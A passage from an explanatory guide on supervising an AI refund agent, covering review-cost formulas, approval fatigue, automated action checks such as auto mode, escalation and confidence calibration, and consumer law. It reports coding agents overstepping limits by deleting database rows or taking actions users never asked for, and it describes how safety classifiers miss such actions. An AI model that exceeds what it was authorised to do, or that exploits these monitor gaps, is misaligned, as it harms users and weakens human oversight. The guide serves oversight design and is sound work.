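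If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is p × L. If somebody does, the shop pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. The review is worth its cost when

p × L > c + p × (1 − d) × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day and ten of them are wrong, so p is 1%. A reviewer paid $30 an hour takes four minutes to check a proposed refund, which costs $2. If reviewers catch every error, the agent should ask before paying refunds above $200 (2 / 0.01). If they catch only 13.6% of errors, the threshold rises to about $1,470 (2 / (0.01 × 0.136)).

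The 13.6% comes from an experiment with a coding agent and is only an illustration here. The shop has to measure what share of wrong refunds its own reviewers catch, for example by adding refunds it knows are wrong to the approval queue and making sure the software never pays them. If the reviewers catch 80%, the threshold is $250, the limit in the table.

When a reviewer catches too few errors to justify the cost, the shop needs another safeguard, such as the end-of-day hold or code that compares the refund with the price on the order. The average loss on a $1,000 refund is $10. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves $1.36 of that but costs $2. Without the review, the shop still loses an average of $10 on each of these refunds. If no safeguard reduces the loss enough, the agent should not take the action at all.

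The loss should include what customers lose, and the cost of a review should include the customer's wait and any correct refunds that the reviewer blocks by mistake. The chance of error, p, varies from refund to refund, so the shop can set a lower review threshold for riskier ones. Its flagger selects about 68 conversations a day, eight of them with a wrong refund. If the shop runs it before payment, p is about 12% for the flagged cases. Even at six minutes per conversation, or $3, a review is then worthwhile for any refund above about $32. A flagged refund for a $64 lamp is therefore worth reviewing, although an ordinary one isn't.

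### Approval fatigue

The share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on how often the agent asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards on a coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to a reviewer and one that sends 500. The second can be less safe because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one. The paper's results come from modelling rather than a study of people.

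The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose 40 refunds a day exceed $250, with an average of $500, and another 360 are between $50 and $250, with an average of $100. With the limit at $250, the reviewers catch 80% of errors, which saves $160 a day, and the reviews cost $80. Lowering the limit to $50 raises the number of reviews to 400 a day. If the reviewers then catch only 30% of errors, they save $168 and the reviews cost $800. The shop spends $720 more to save an extra $8, and it loses more on large refunds than before.

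Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most of the actions are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A perfect reviewer of the shop's refunds would approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they found a danger. Still, the gap suggests that they think harder about plans than about single actions.

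Anthropic also reports a more direct test of this. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

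In an independent study, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, so warning people about the risks may not be enough. However, the data are self-reports from volunteers, and the link with incidents may arise because the developers who use agents most also hear of the most incidents.

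*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions, the model about 54%, and the group that set rules about 40%.

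People may catch anywhere from 14% to 60% of errors, depending on the setting. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the prompts were bad, which probably kept people alert. In the shop, only one refund in a hundred is wrong, so its reviewers could easily perform more like Anthropic's testers.

The group with standing rules did worst because its members rarely set firm ones. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most of the unwanted actions the agent took were ones a participant had approved when it asked. A product owner could make the same mistake by marking every difficult row of the action table "ask first", which only defers the decision to a busy reviewer who has four minutes to make it.

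Reviewers also need enough information to know when to refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information a reviewer needs may not be in the action itself. For example, the shop's reviewer can tell very little from the prompt "Approve refund of $640?" She could decide better if it also said that the table arrived 26 days ago, the customer's photo shows a cracked leg, and this is the customer's third refund this month.

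### Letting software do the checking

An automated action check is a classifier that allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode that allowed edits inside the project and harmless actions, such as reading a file, without a check. A fast classifier checked all other actions and was instructed to block when in doubt. In Anthropic's tests, this first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The classifier then re-examined flagged actions with more reasoning, which reduced the wrongly blocked share to 0.4%. It saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't talk it into a bad decision. After a block, the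 agent looked for a safer way to do the task. A person had to step in if the classifier blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The second look also lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up some code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

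In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw (89%), including 800 that a tester approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so having a person click through prompts as well would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions where people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% of flagged sessions did.

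### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic designed and published the comparison, sells the product, and benefits when customers leave its agents running for longer. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than somebody working on her employer's database. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The August article doesn't report how often auto mode wrongly blocked harmless actions, which matters because a check can always catch more dangerous actions by blocking more of everything.

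The figures from real sessions are weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic also doesn't say how many sessions it examined or what share of each mode's sessions its systems had flagged. If they flagged, for example, 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, auto mode would be slightly worse, with serious unrequested harm in about seven sessions per 10,000, compared with six in manual mode. A model also graded the harm and could have misjudged what users wanted.

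Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. The experiment is good evidence that the automated check beats a person clicking through a long series of prompts. It is much weaker evidence about how the check compares with a careful reviewer who sees a few important cases a day. In its earlier account, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action by hand.

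In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Anthropic hired outside firms to attack auto mode's check and reports mostly good results, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to tools or data that could cause harm.

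In a 22 October update to its August article, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The article's data is specifically about Claude Code, so it doesn't show how well the check works elsewhere.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although it has just reported that people rarely catch dangerous commands. An engineer who checks one planned change to a live database is in a very different position from a tester on her fiftieth prompt. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of case studies that Anthropic published, describes some customers who already work this way. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks every tool call when he works on production systems. At Garner Health, a manager has set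 auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban the most dangerous commands.

The refund shop couldn't copy Anthropic's check unchanged, because that check depends heavily on what the user has authorised. A programmer normally has the right to decide what happens to her own project, but a customer has no right to decide what happens to the shop's money, and may want a larger refund than the policy allows. The shop's check would have to compare each refund with the policy and the order record, and treat the customer's request only as a claim to verify.

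#### Cursor's Auto-review

Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe how Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, developed a similar check. The team took about 12 hours of employees' sessions, removed duplicates and labelled the remaining 6,122 actions. It added invented examples of rare dangers, such as an agent reading passwords. It also ran the same cases repeatedly, and when the results were inconsistent, such as six allowed and four blocked, it usually concluded that the check's rules were too vague.

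Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Auto-review can open files before it decides, because whether a script is safe to run depends on what it contains. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and explains each block to the agent, which can often continue in another way. About 7% of chats include at least one interruption for the user.

These figures show that the check doesn't disturb people much, but they don't show that it is safe. Gomes and McPeak, who both work on the product, give no miss rate. A check that blocked 4% of actions at random would look the same in these figures. If the refund shop bought such a product, the product owner would need to ask how many wrong refunds it lets through and test it on the shop's own cases.

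### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users of coding agents seem to supervise them differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

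Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone.

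The study doesn't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is more like ordinary teamwork than an emergency stop.

The refund agent differs from this because nobody watches its conversations as they happen, so nobody can interrupt, and its actions are harder to undo. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example. When the refund agent handles a broken lamp, two of its five tool calls are a payment and an email. The shop can benefit from watching only if it creates time to intervene, for instance by holding payments until the end of the day and having somebody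 read the flagged ones first.

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

The current version of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, recommends that companies define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval. Examples include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users can also set their own checkpoints, such as a spending limit.

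The framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is how the shop's limit works. But its advice on payments, taken literally, would require approval for all of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds. Those approvals would take 67 hours and cost $2,000 a day, to prevent wrong refunds worth about $640. The framework itself says that continuous oversight of everything becomes impractical at scale.

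Companies that sell agents have made similar arguments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to human reviewers. Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. All three companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, though the experiments on fatigue offer some support for their arguments.

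IMDA says approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and that for high-risk actions the reviewer may have to write down a reason before deciding. In complicated cases, it may be better to let the reviewer edit the agent's plan than to offer only "yes" and "no". At the shop, the reviewer could then reduce a $640 refund to $320 because only one of two chairs arrived damaged.

IMDA also recommends checking whether the reviewers are still paying attention. It suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast answers may mean that they approve everything. Response times could be useful to the shop, because nobody can properly check 40 refunds in five minutes. Rejection rates are less informative when only 1% of refunds are wrong. With 40 requests a day, even a perfect reviewer would reject only about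 two in a working week, and a careless one might reject none without anybody noticing. The shop could identify a careless reviewer much sooner by planting errors among the requests.

Under the framework, the agent should not act if the approval system fails or the reviewer is unreachable. At the shop, a $640 refund requested at midnight has to wait until morning, and the agent should tell the customer so instead of promising the money.

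### Widening and narrowing the limits

The action table is only a starting point. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, beginning with trained users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems. For example, Singapore's Government Technology Agency first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for less critical systems and without connections to outside tools, and used that period to build controls for a wider release. The shop could begin by letting the agent refund up to $50, then raise the limit as evidence accumulates.

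The product owner should not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the agent can act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Somebody needs to check the decisions independently.

Suppose the product owner wants to raise the limit from $250 to $400, and 20 refunds a day fall between those amounts. The returns manager grades a month of these refunds, 600 in all, without seeing the reviewers' decisions. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, reviewing a $400 refund is worthwhile only when at least 0.625% of such refunds are wrong (2 / (0.8 × 400)). If all 600 were right, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%, so it can raise the limit. If two were wrong, the measured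 rate is only 0.33%, but the true rate could be above 1%, so the agent should keep asking about refunds above $250.

Raising the limit can also change what customers claim. If dishonest customers learn that the agent pays up to $400 without asking a person, they may start to claim $390. The shop should watch for a cluster of refunds just below the new limit and keep reviewing a random sample of them.

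Lowering a limit should require less evidence than raising it. If wrong refunds seem to have doubled to 2% of all refunds, the same formula puts the limit at $125. The shop can lower it that day and investigate afterwards, because a week of extra reviews costs little compared with a month of wrong payments. If the problem could affect every customer, the shop may have to stop the agent altogether.

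Some changes justify narrower limits before anything goes wrong. IMDA suggests reviewing an agent when its model, its tools, the business or the law changes, or when its performance gets worse. If the shop starts selling furniture, the agent's error rate for lamps may not apply to the new products. The shop could require approval for all furniture refunds at first, then relax that rule once the returns manager has graded enough of them.

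Following the formula is dangerous in one case, when reviewers get worse at catching errors. If they tire and catch 50% of planted errors instead of 80%, the formula raises the limit from $250 to $400, which gives the agent more freedom. The shop should keep the limit at $250 and try to restore the reviewers' attention, perhaps by no longer sending them requests they almost never need to refuse or by showing them more about each case.

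## Handing a case to a person

Three weeks after her first conversation, the customer with the cracked lamp writes to the shop again. Her $64 refund never arrived, her old card has expired, and she wants the money on a new one. The agent looks it up and finds that her bank rejected the refund. Her request is reasonable, but an impostor with access to her email account would ask for the same thing. The shop requires a person's approval for any refund to a different card, so the agent passes the case to the support team.

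### What should trigger a handover

In her case, a rule triggered the handover. A handover can also start when the customer asks for a person, the agent keeps failing, or the agent reports that it is unsure.

A customer's request for a person is the easiest trigger to detect, and the shop's specification requires the agent to always honour it. But customers have to know that something is wrong before they ask. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that her 30 days have run out, she may believe it.

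Engineers can test escalation rules before launch, and code can enforce many of them. A rule might escalate a case because of the amount involved, a failed identity check or a legal threat. But rules catch only what somebody anticipated, and rules that look for particular words cause false alarms. For example, a rule that looks for "lawyer" will escalate the case of a customer who mentions buying a lamp as a present for a lawyer.

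Handing a case to a person after repeated failures catches some problems that nobody anticipated. The shop might do this after two failed identity checks or three tool errors. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, Salesforce's Agentforce can be set to offer a person after a fixed period without a resolution. These triggers fire only once the customer is already annoyed, and they miss cases where the agent gives a wrong answer on the first attempt without any visible trouble.

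An agent that could detect its own uncertainty could pass on unexpected problems early. Whether agents can do this is a research question, but the shop can also check its own results. Suppose 120 of its 2,000 daily conversations need a person and the agent passes on 160. (The release test implied about 330 a day, but live requests have been simpler.) Staff label each case afterwards.

| Trigger | Cases passed on | Cases that needed a person |
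|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | 30 | 30 |
| The refund is over $250 or goes to a different card | 44 | 44 |
| Another rule fires | 36 | 10 |
| The agent fails repeatedly | 25 | 7 |
| The agent reports uncertainty | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 160 | 96 |

The agent caught 96 of the 120 cases, or 80%. That rate overstates the agent's own ability to spot them, because 74 of the 96 came from the first two rows, where code or the customer flagged the case. The agent caught only 22 of the other 46 cases that needed a person, such as suspected fraud or a question the policy doesn't cover.

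### Whether agents know when to ask

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of difficulty, but Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

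*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested the decision to escalate more directly. Eight models received cases from records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or readers judged a comment toxic. Each model predicted the human decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. In most runs, the prompt also included the reliability of a simple rule for that kind of case, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This let the researchers compare how models behaved at the same odds.

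The models differed widely in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions only when the stated accuracy fell to about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how cautious it would be. Switching to a new model could therefore double or halve the work of the shop's support team, even if the agent's instructions stayed the same.

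When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the researchers inferred each model's implied accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its implied accuracy was up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

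When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, and let it reason for longer, it made the better choice by that measure 87% of the time, up from 65%. A small model that they trained to weigh wrong actions against escalations scored 100%, but its prompt still stated how likely it was to be right, so it only had to do the arithmetic. The refund agent has no such figure when it judges a claim about a broken lamp. Without the figure, the trained model made up its own and scored about 84%.

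These were yes-or-no predictions without tools. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that worked through whole tasks. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. After seeing the finished work, the copies of GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of the attempts succeeded. The average estimate was 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded in 22% of its attempts, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 27%.

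The estimates also barely separated successful runs from failed ones. If you pick one success and one failure at random, the three models' estimates were higher for the success between 51% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, although the difference could be chance. During the work, Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, so an escalation trigger based on falling confidence would have fired in almost all of them. On average, confidence fell further in the runs that succeeded (46 percentage points) than in those that failed (38).

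Newer models have replaced all three, and refund requests are much easier than these tasks, so the gap may not be the same size at the shop.

### Checking stated confidence against results

The shop can use the agent's confidence figure to decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent should escalate when its chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of a mistake). This is equivalent to the approval rule in the shop's action limits if the reviewer catches every error. A 12-minute handover at $30 an hour costs $6, so if a mistake costs the price of a $64 lamp, the threshold is 1 − 6/64, or about 91%.

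Suppose the agent states its confidence in every decision, and the returns manager grades 1,000 of them without seeing the figures.

| Stated confidence | Decisions graded | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 960 | 922 | 96% |
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

If the agent took both figures literally, it would never escalate a $64 refund, because both are above the 91% threshold. But the grades show that "95%" means about 70% in practice, so the agent should hand every such case to a person. Even allowing for the small sample, the true figure is probably no higher than 82%, which is still below the threshold.

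*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that stated confidence can help to rank cases but isn't a probability until it has been recalibrated. Recalibration can't add information, though. Kaddour and colleagues could correct GPT's figures almost perfectly on average, but the corrected figures still didn't separate its successes from its failures. If an agent succeeded on 35% of tasks and said "35%" about every one, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a trigger for escalation. The shop therefore has to check whether low confidence picks out the bad decisions, as well as whether the figures match actual success rates.

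Here, the 40 less confident decisions include 12 of the 50 mistakes. The agent reported 99% confidence in the other 38, so no confidence threshold can flag them without sending nearly every case to a person.

Training may eventually help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a small model when its confidence matched its results. In two text-based environments, the model learned to recognise early which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded too rarely for the researchers to tell whether the training worked.

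### Missed and needless handovers

The agent handed 160 cases to a person, of which 96 (60%) needed one and 64 did not. It missed another 24 cases that needed a person, so it caught 96 of 120 such cases (80%).

The agent needlessly transferred 64 of 1,880 ordinary requests, or 3.4%, which is within the specification's 10% limit. But it caught only 80% of the cases that needed a person, and the specification requires 98%. The agent transferred all 150 such cases in the release test, so either live cases differ from the test cases or somebody has changed the agent since. One likely reason is that the test used old tickets that staff had already recognised as difficult, whereas a live customer might mention in passing that the lamp gave her son a shock, and ask only for a refund.

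The product owner should usually worry more about missed cases than needless handovers. The 64 needless handovers cost $384 a day in staff time. If each of the 24 missed cases costs the shop or its customers the price of a lamp, the total is $1,536, and the electric shock could cost far more. At those prices, the shop should accept up to ten needless handovers to catch one more case that needs a person.

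Missed cases are also harder to see, because they never enter the queue. Support staff can work out the 60% from their own labels, but to work out the 80% catch rate, someone has to check conversations that the agent finished. The reviewer who reads 40 random conversations a day would see about 14 missed cases in a month. From those, the shop could estimate that it misses between 13 and 39 a day, which puts the true catch rate between about 71% and 88%. Complaints, disputed card payments and repeat contacts reveal further missed cases, and an engineer can search finished conversations for words such as "shock" or "burn" in a few minutes.

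### Waiting in the queue

The lamp customer is now waiting. Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 agents they studied could work asynchronously, so pausing for a person causes their teams little trouble. The other five had to respond in real time. The shop's agent talks to people who expect an answer in the chat, so it has to manage the delay.

The agent tells the customer that an employee must approve a refund to a new card, that this protects her account, and that she will get an answer by four o'clock, but it doesn't promise the refund. The software blocks further refunds on the order so that she can't receive two payments by starting a second conversation. It also links any new message from her to the open case. If four o'clock passes without an answer, the software alerts a supervisor and gives her a new time. The agent never decides the case itself, even if no employee has answered.

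Whether she hears by four depends on staffing. At an average of 12 minutes each, 160 cases take 32 hours a day, so the shop needs six people if each has six productive hours. If the agent passed on 12% of conversations, the shop would have 240 cases, which would take 48 hours and need eight people. The rate could easily rise that far. If the shop acted on the confidence check by passing on the least confident 4% of the decisions the agent now makes alone, it would add about 74 cases a day.

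Six people can handle 180 cases a day. If 240 arrive each day, 60 are left over, and after five working days 300 customers are waiting. A new case then waits more than a day and a half. Even on an ordinary day, the six can handle only 30 cases an hour, so if 40 customers arrive between noon and one, the last will wait about 20 minutes. A full queue also changes the balance between the two errors, because each needless handover delays somebody who needs help. The shop should at least put injuries and suspected fraud first and offer other customers a call at a fixed time.

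The easiest way to shorten the queue is to tell the agent to finish more cases by itself. Suppose it then passes on 90 cases a day, 66 of which need a person. The share of conversations it finishes rises from 92% to 95.5%, the share of handovers that are justified rises from 60% to 73%, and staff time falls from 32 hours to 18. Every figure the support team can see improves, but missed cases rise from 24 a day to 54. Customers will dispute some of the agent's decisions in those cases weeks later, and by then the shop may have laid off half the team.

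### Companies that brought people back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that managers were asking staff to work overtime. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* quotes the bank as saying that the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Thubron, in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*, says the bot couldn't do the job as well as a person. The bank didn't admit that in its statement, or settle whether calls had risen or fallen.

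The payments company Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of about 700 customer-service employees, but the company began hiring people again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that Klarna still uses AI for routine enquiries and sends complicated ones to people.

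Neither company has published how many cases its system should have passed to a person but didn't, so we can't tell whether missed handovers caused these reversals. But both are large companies that judged their need for staff from early figures and then changed their minds, the bank within weeks. Staffing for the refund agent should therefore fall only after the late results are in.

### What the employee receives

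An employee called Maya picks up the lamp case at half past two. If she receives only the chat, she has to repeat the agent's work, and the customer may have to repeat her story. If she receives only a summary written by the model, she may inherit its mistakes. The shop gives her a record like this:

```
Case 2207: refund to a different card
    Request: pay the $64 lamp refund to a new card
    Verified facts (copied from the tools)
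        Customer 7719, order 30442, one lamp, $64
        Refund 9915 issued 21 days ago, rejected by her bank on day 3
        Email address and order number match the account
    Customer's claims (not verified)
        The old card has expired
        The new card belongs to her
    Actions taken
        No second refund issued; further refunds on the order blocked
        Customer told to expect an answer by 4 p.m.
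    Reason for stopping: rule on refunds to a different card
    Options
        Approve after calling the phone number on the account
        Ask for more proof of identity
        Refuse and explain why
    Agent's proposal: hidden until a decision is entered
    Full transcripts: runs 58213 and 61940
```

Code fills in the verified facts from the tool results. The model may draft the request and the claims, but it must not move anything between the verified facts and the claims. In a fluent paragraph, "The new card belongs to her" would look like a fact, when it is the one claim Maya has to check. She can see where to look from the reason the agent stopped, and she can see from the list of actions that the agent has already made a refund, so she doesn't issue it again.

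The record hides the agent's proposal because people who see a plausible answer first may look only for reasons to accept it. Kaddour and colleagues found something similar in models. Average overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points when they told a model to look for bugs instead of judging whether the work was correct. In one case, a model estimated that a plausible one-line change had an 85% chance of success. The version told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would discard the result, and estimated 25%. They didn't test human reviewers, so this is only a reason to try the idea with people.

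The shop can easily test this by showing staff the agent's proposal in a random half of cases. If staff agree with the agent 97% of the time when they see its proposal and 88% when they don't, seeing the proposal changes about nine decisions in every hundred. The returns manager can then grade a sample from each half to see which decisions were better. Staff probably take longer without the proposal, so the shop might eventually hide it only where a mistake would be expensive.

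Maya also needs the authority to decide. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that access to a human representative will help customers if the representative has to follow a script or lacks authority, as National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports. At the shop, support staff can approve a refund to a different card, the returns manager decides questions that the policy doesn't answer, and injuries and legal threats go to whoever handles the shop's legal affairs. One of them is listed in the record as the owner, so it's clear who is responsible for the case.

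Maya calls the number on the account, and the customer confirms that she asked for the change. Maya checks that the rejected $64 has come back to the shop, then issues a new refund with a new request key, because the payment provider would ignore a second payment with the old key. She writes to the customer herself, apologises for the three-week wait and says when the money should arrive. If she had refused, she would have explained why and how to challenge the decision.

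The shop keeps the case open for another week because the first refund also looked successful until the bank rejected it on the third day. It closes the case only if the bank has not rejected this refund by then. Maya's last task is to record whether the case needed a person. The figure of 96 comes from these records.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 takes effect on the same postponed dates as the monitoring duties, December 2027 and August 2028, and like them it probably doesn't cover the refund agent.

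Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such decisions when a contract requires it, when the law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Refusing a customer $64 for a lamp may not be significant enough, though it involves their legal rights. The answer is less obvious for a $900 table.

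Article 22 of the GDPR still applies if a person simply approves whatever the system decides. European data-protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an agent's proposals if staff almost always accept them.

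Laws on access to a person apply more directly to customer service. California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably excludes the shop. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), says chatbots have become increasingly prevalent "and everybody hates them". National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains that customers must have a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. Fines run up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones.

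PYMNTS reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the law because a fixed deadline would push staff to end calls early. That is a risk for a team with a full queue, although a business that makes a reasonable effort complies even if it misses the 15-minute deadline. A narrower California law has applied to food-delivery platforms since January 2026. It requires refunds to the original payment method and access to a person when automation can't resolve the problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*.

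On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would extend to smaller companies and give consumers the right to communicate with a human in customer service. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* describes this as an option for existing customers who can't find a solution, and says chatbots would remain legal. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

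New York City proposed its own rule in October 2026 that explicitly covers refunds. A business would have to offer a single-step transfer to a person, such as a button, or instructions for getting human help when nobody is available. It would also have to keep machine-readable records of these conversations for at least three years. If the rule passes in that form and the shop serves customers in the city, the shop will probably have to drop its plan to delete their messages after 90 days.

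## Pausing or rolling back the whole agent

Handing a case to Maya helps one customer. The shop has 2,000 conversations a day, so if the agent repeats the mistake, it may affect another customer in less than a minute.

### A bad case or a bad agent

The specification permits ten wrong refunds a day, so one doesn't show that the agent is broken. The shop needs to know whether the same cause will affect other customers, and it can find out by rerunning the case ten times on its test copy. If the agent goes wrong once, the customer was probably unlucky. If it goes wrong every time, everyone with a similar request will get the same error, and the shop can check the run records to see how many already have.

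Support staff can't do this analysis before every decision, so the shop defines severity levels before launch.

| Severity | Example | Response | Whom to tell, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A $64 refund on the wrong order, or a rude reply | Repair the case and leave the agent running | The returns manager, at the weekly review |
| Serious | 20 wrong refunds in a day, or a fault that affects a whole group of customers | Remove the refund tool or roll back within an hour | The product owner and the engineer within an hour, and affected customers within two days |
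| Critical | A refund without an identity check, or one customer's order history sent to another | Stop the agent immediately | The shop's director, engineer and legal adviser immediately, and the payment provider within an hour if money is involved |

If the agent exposes personal data, the GDPR generally requires the shop to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

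### What the shop needs before launch

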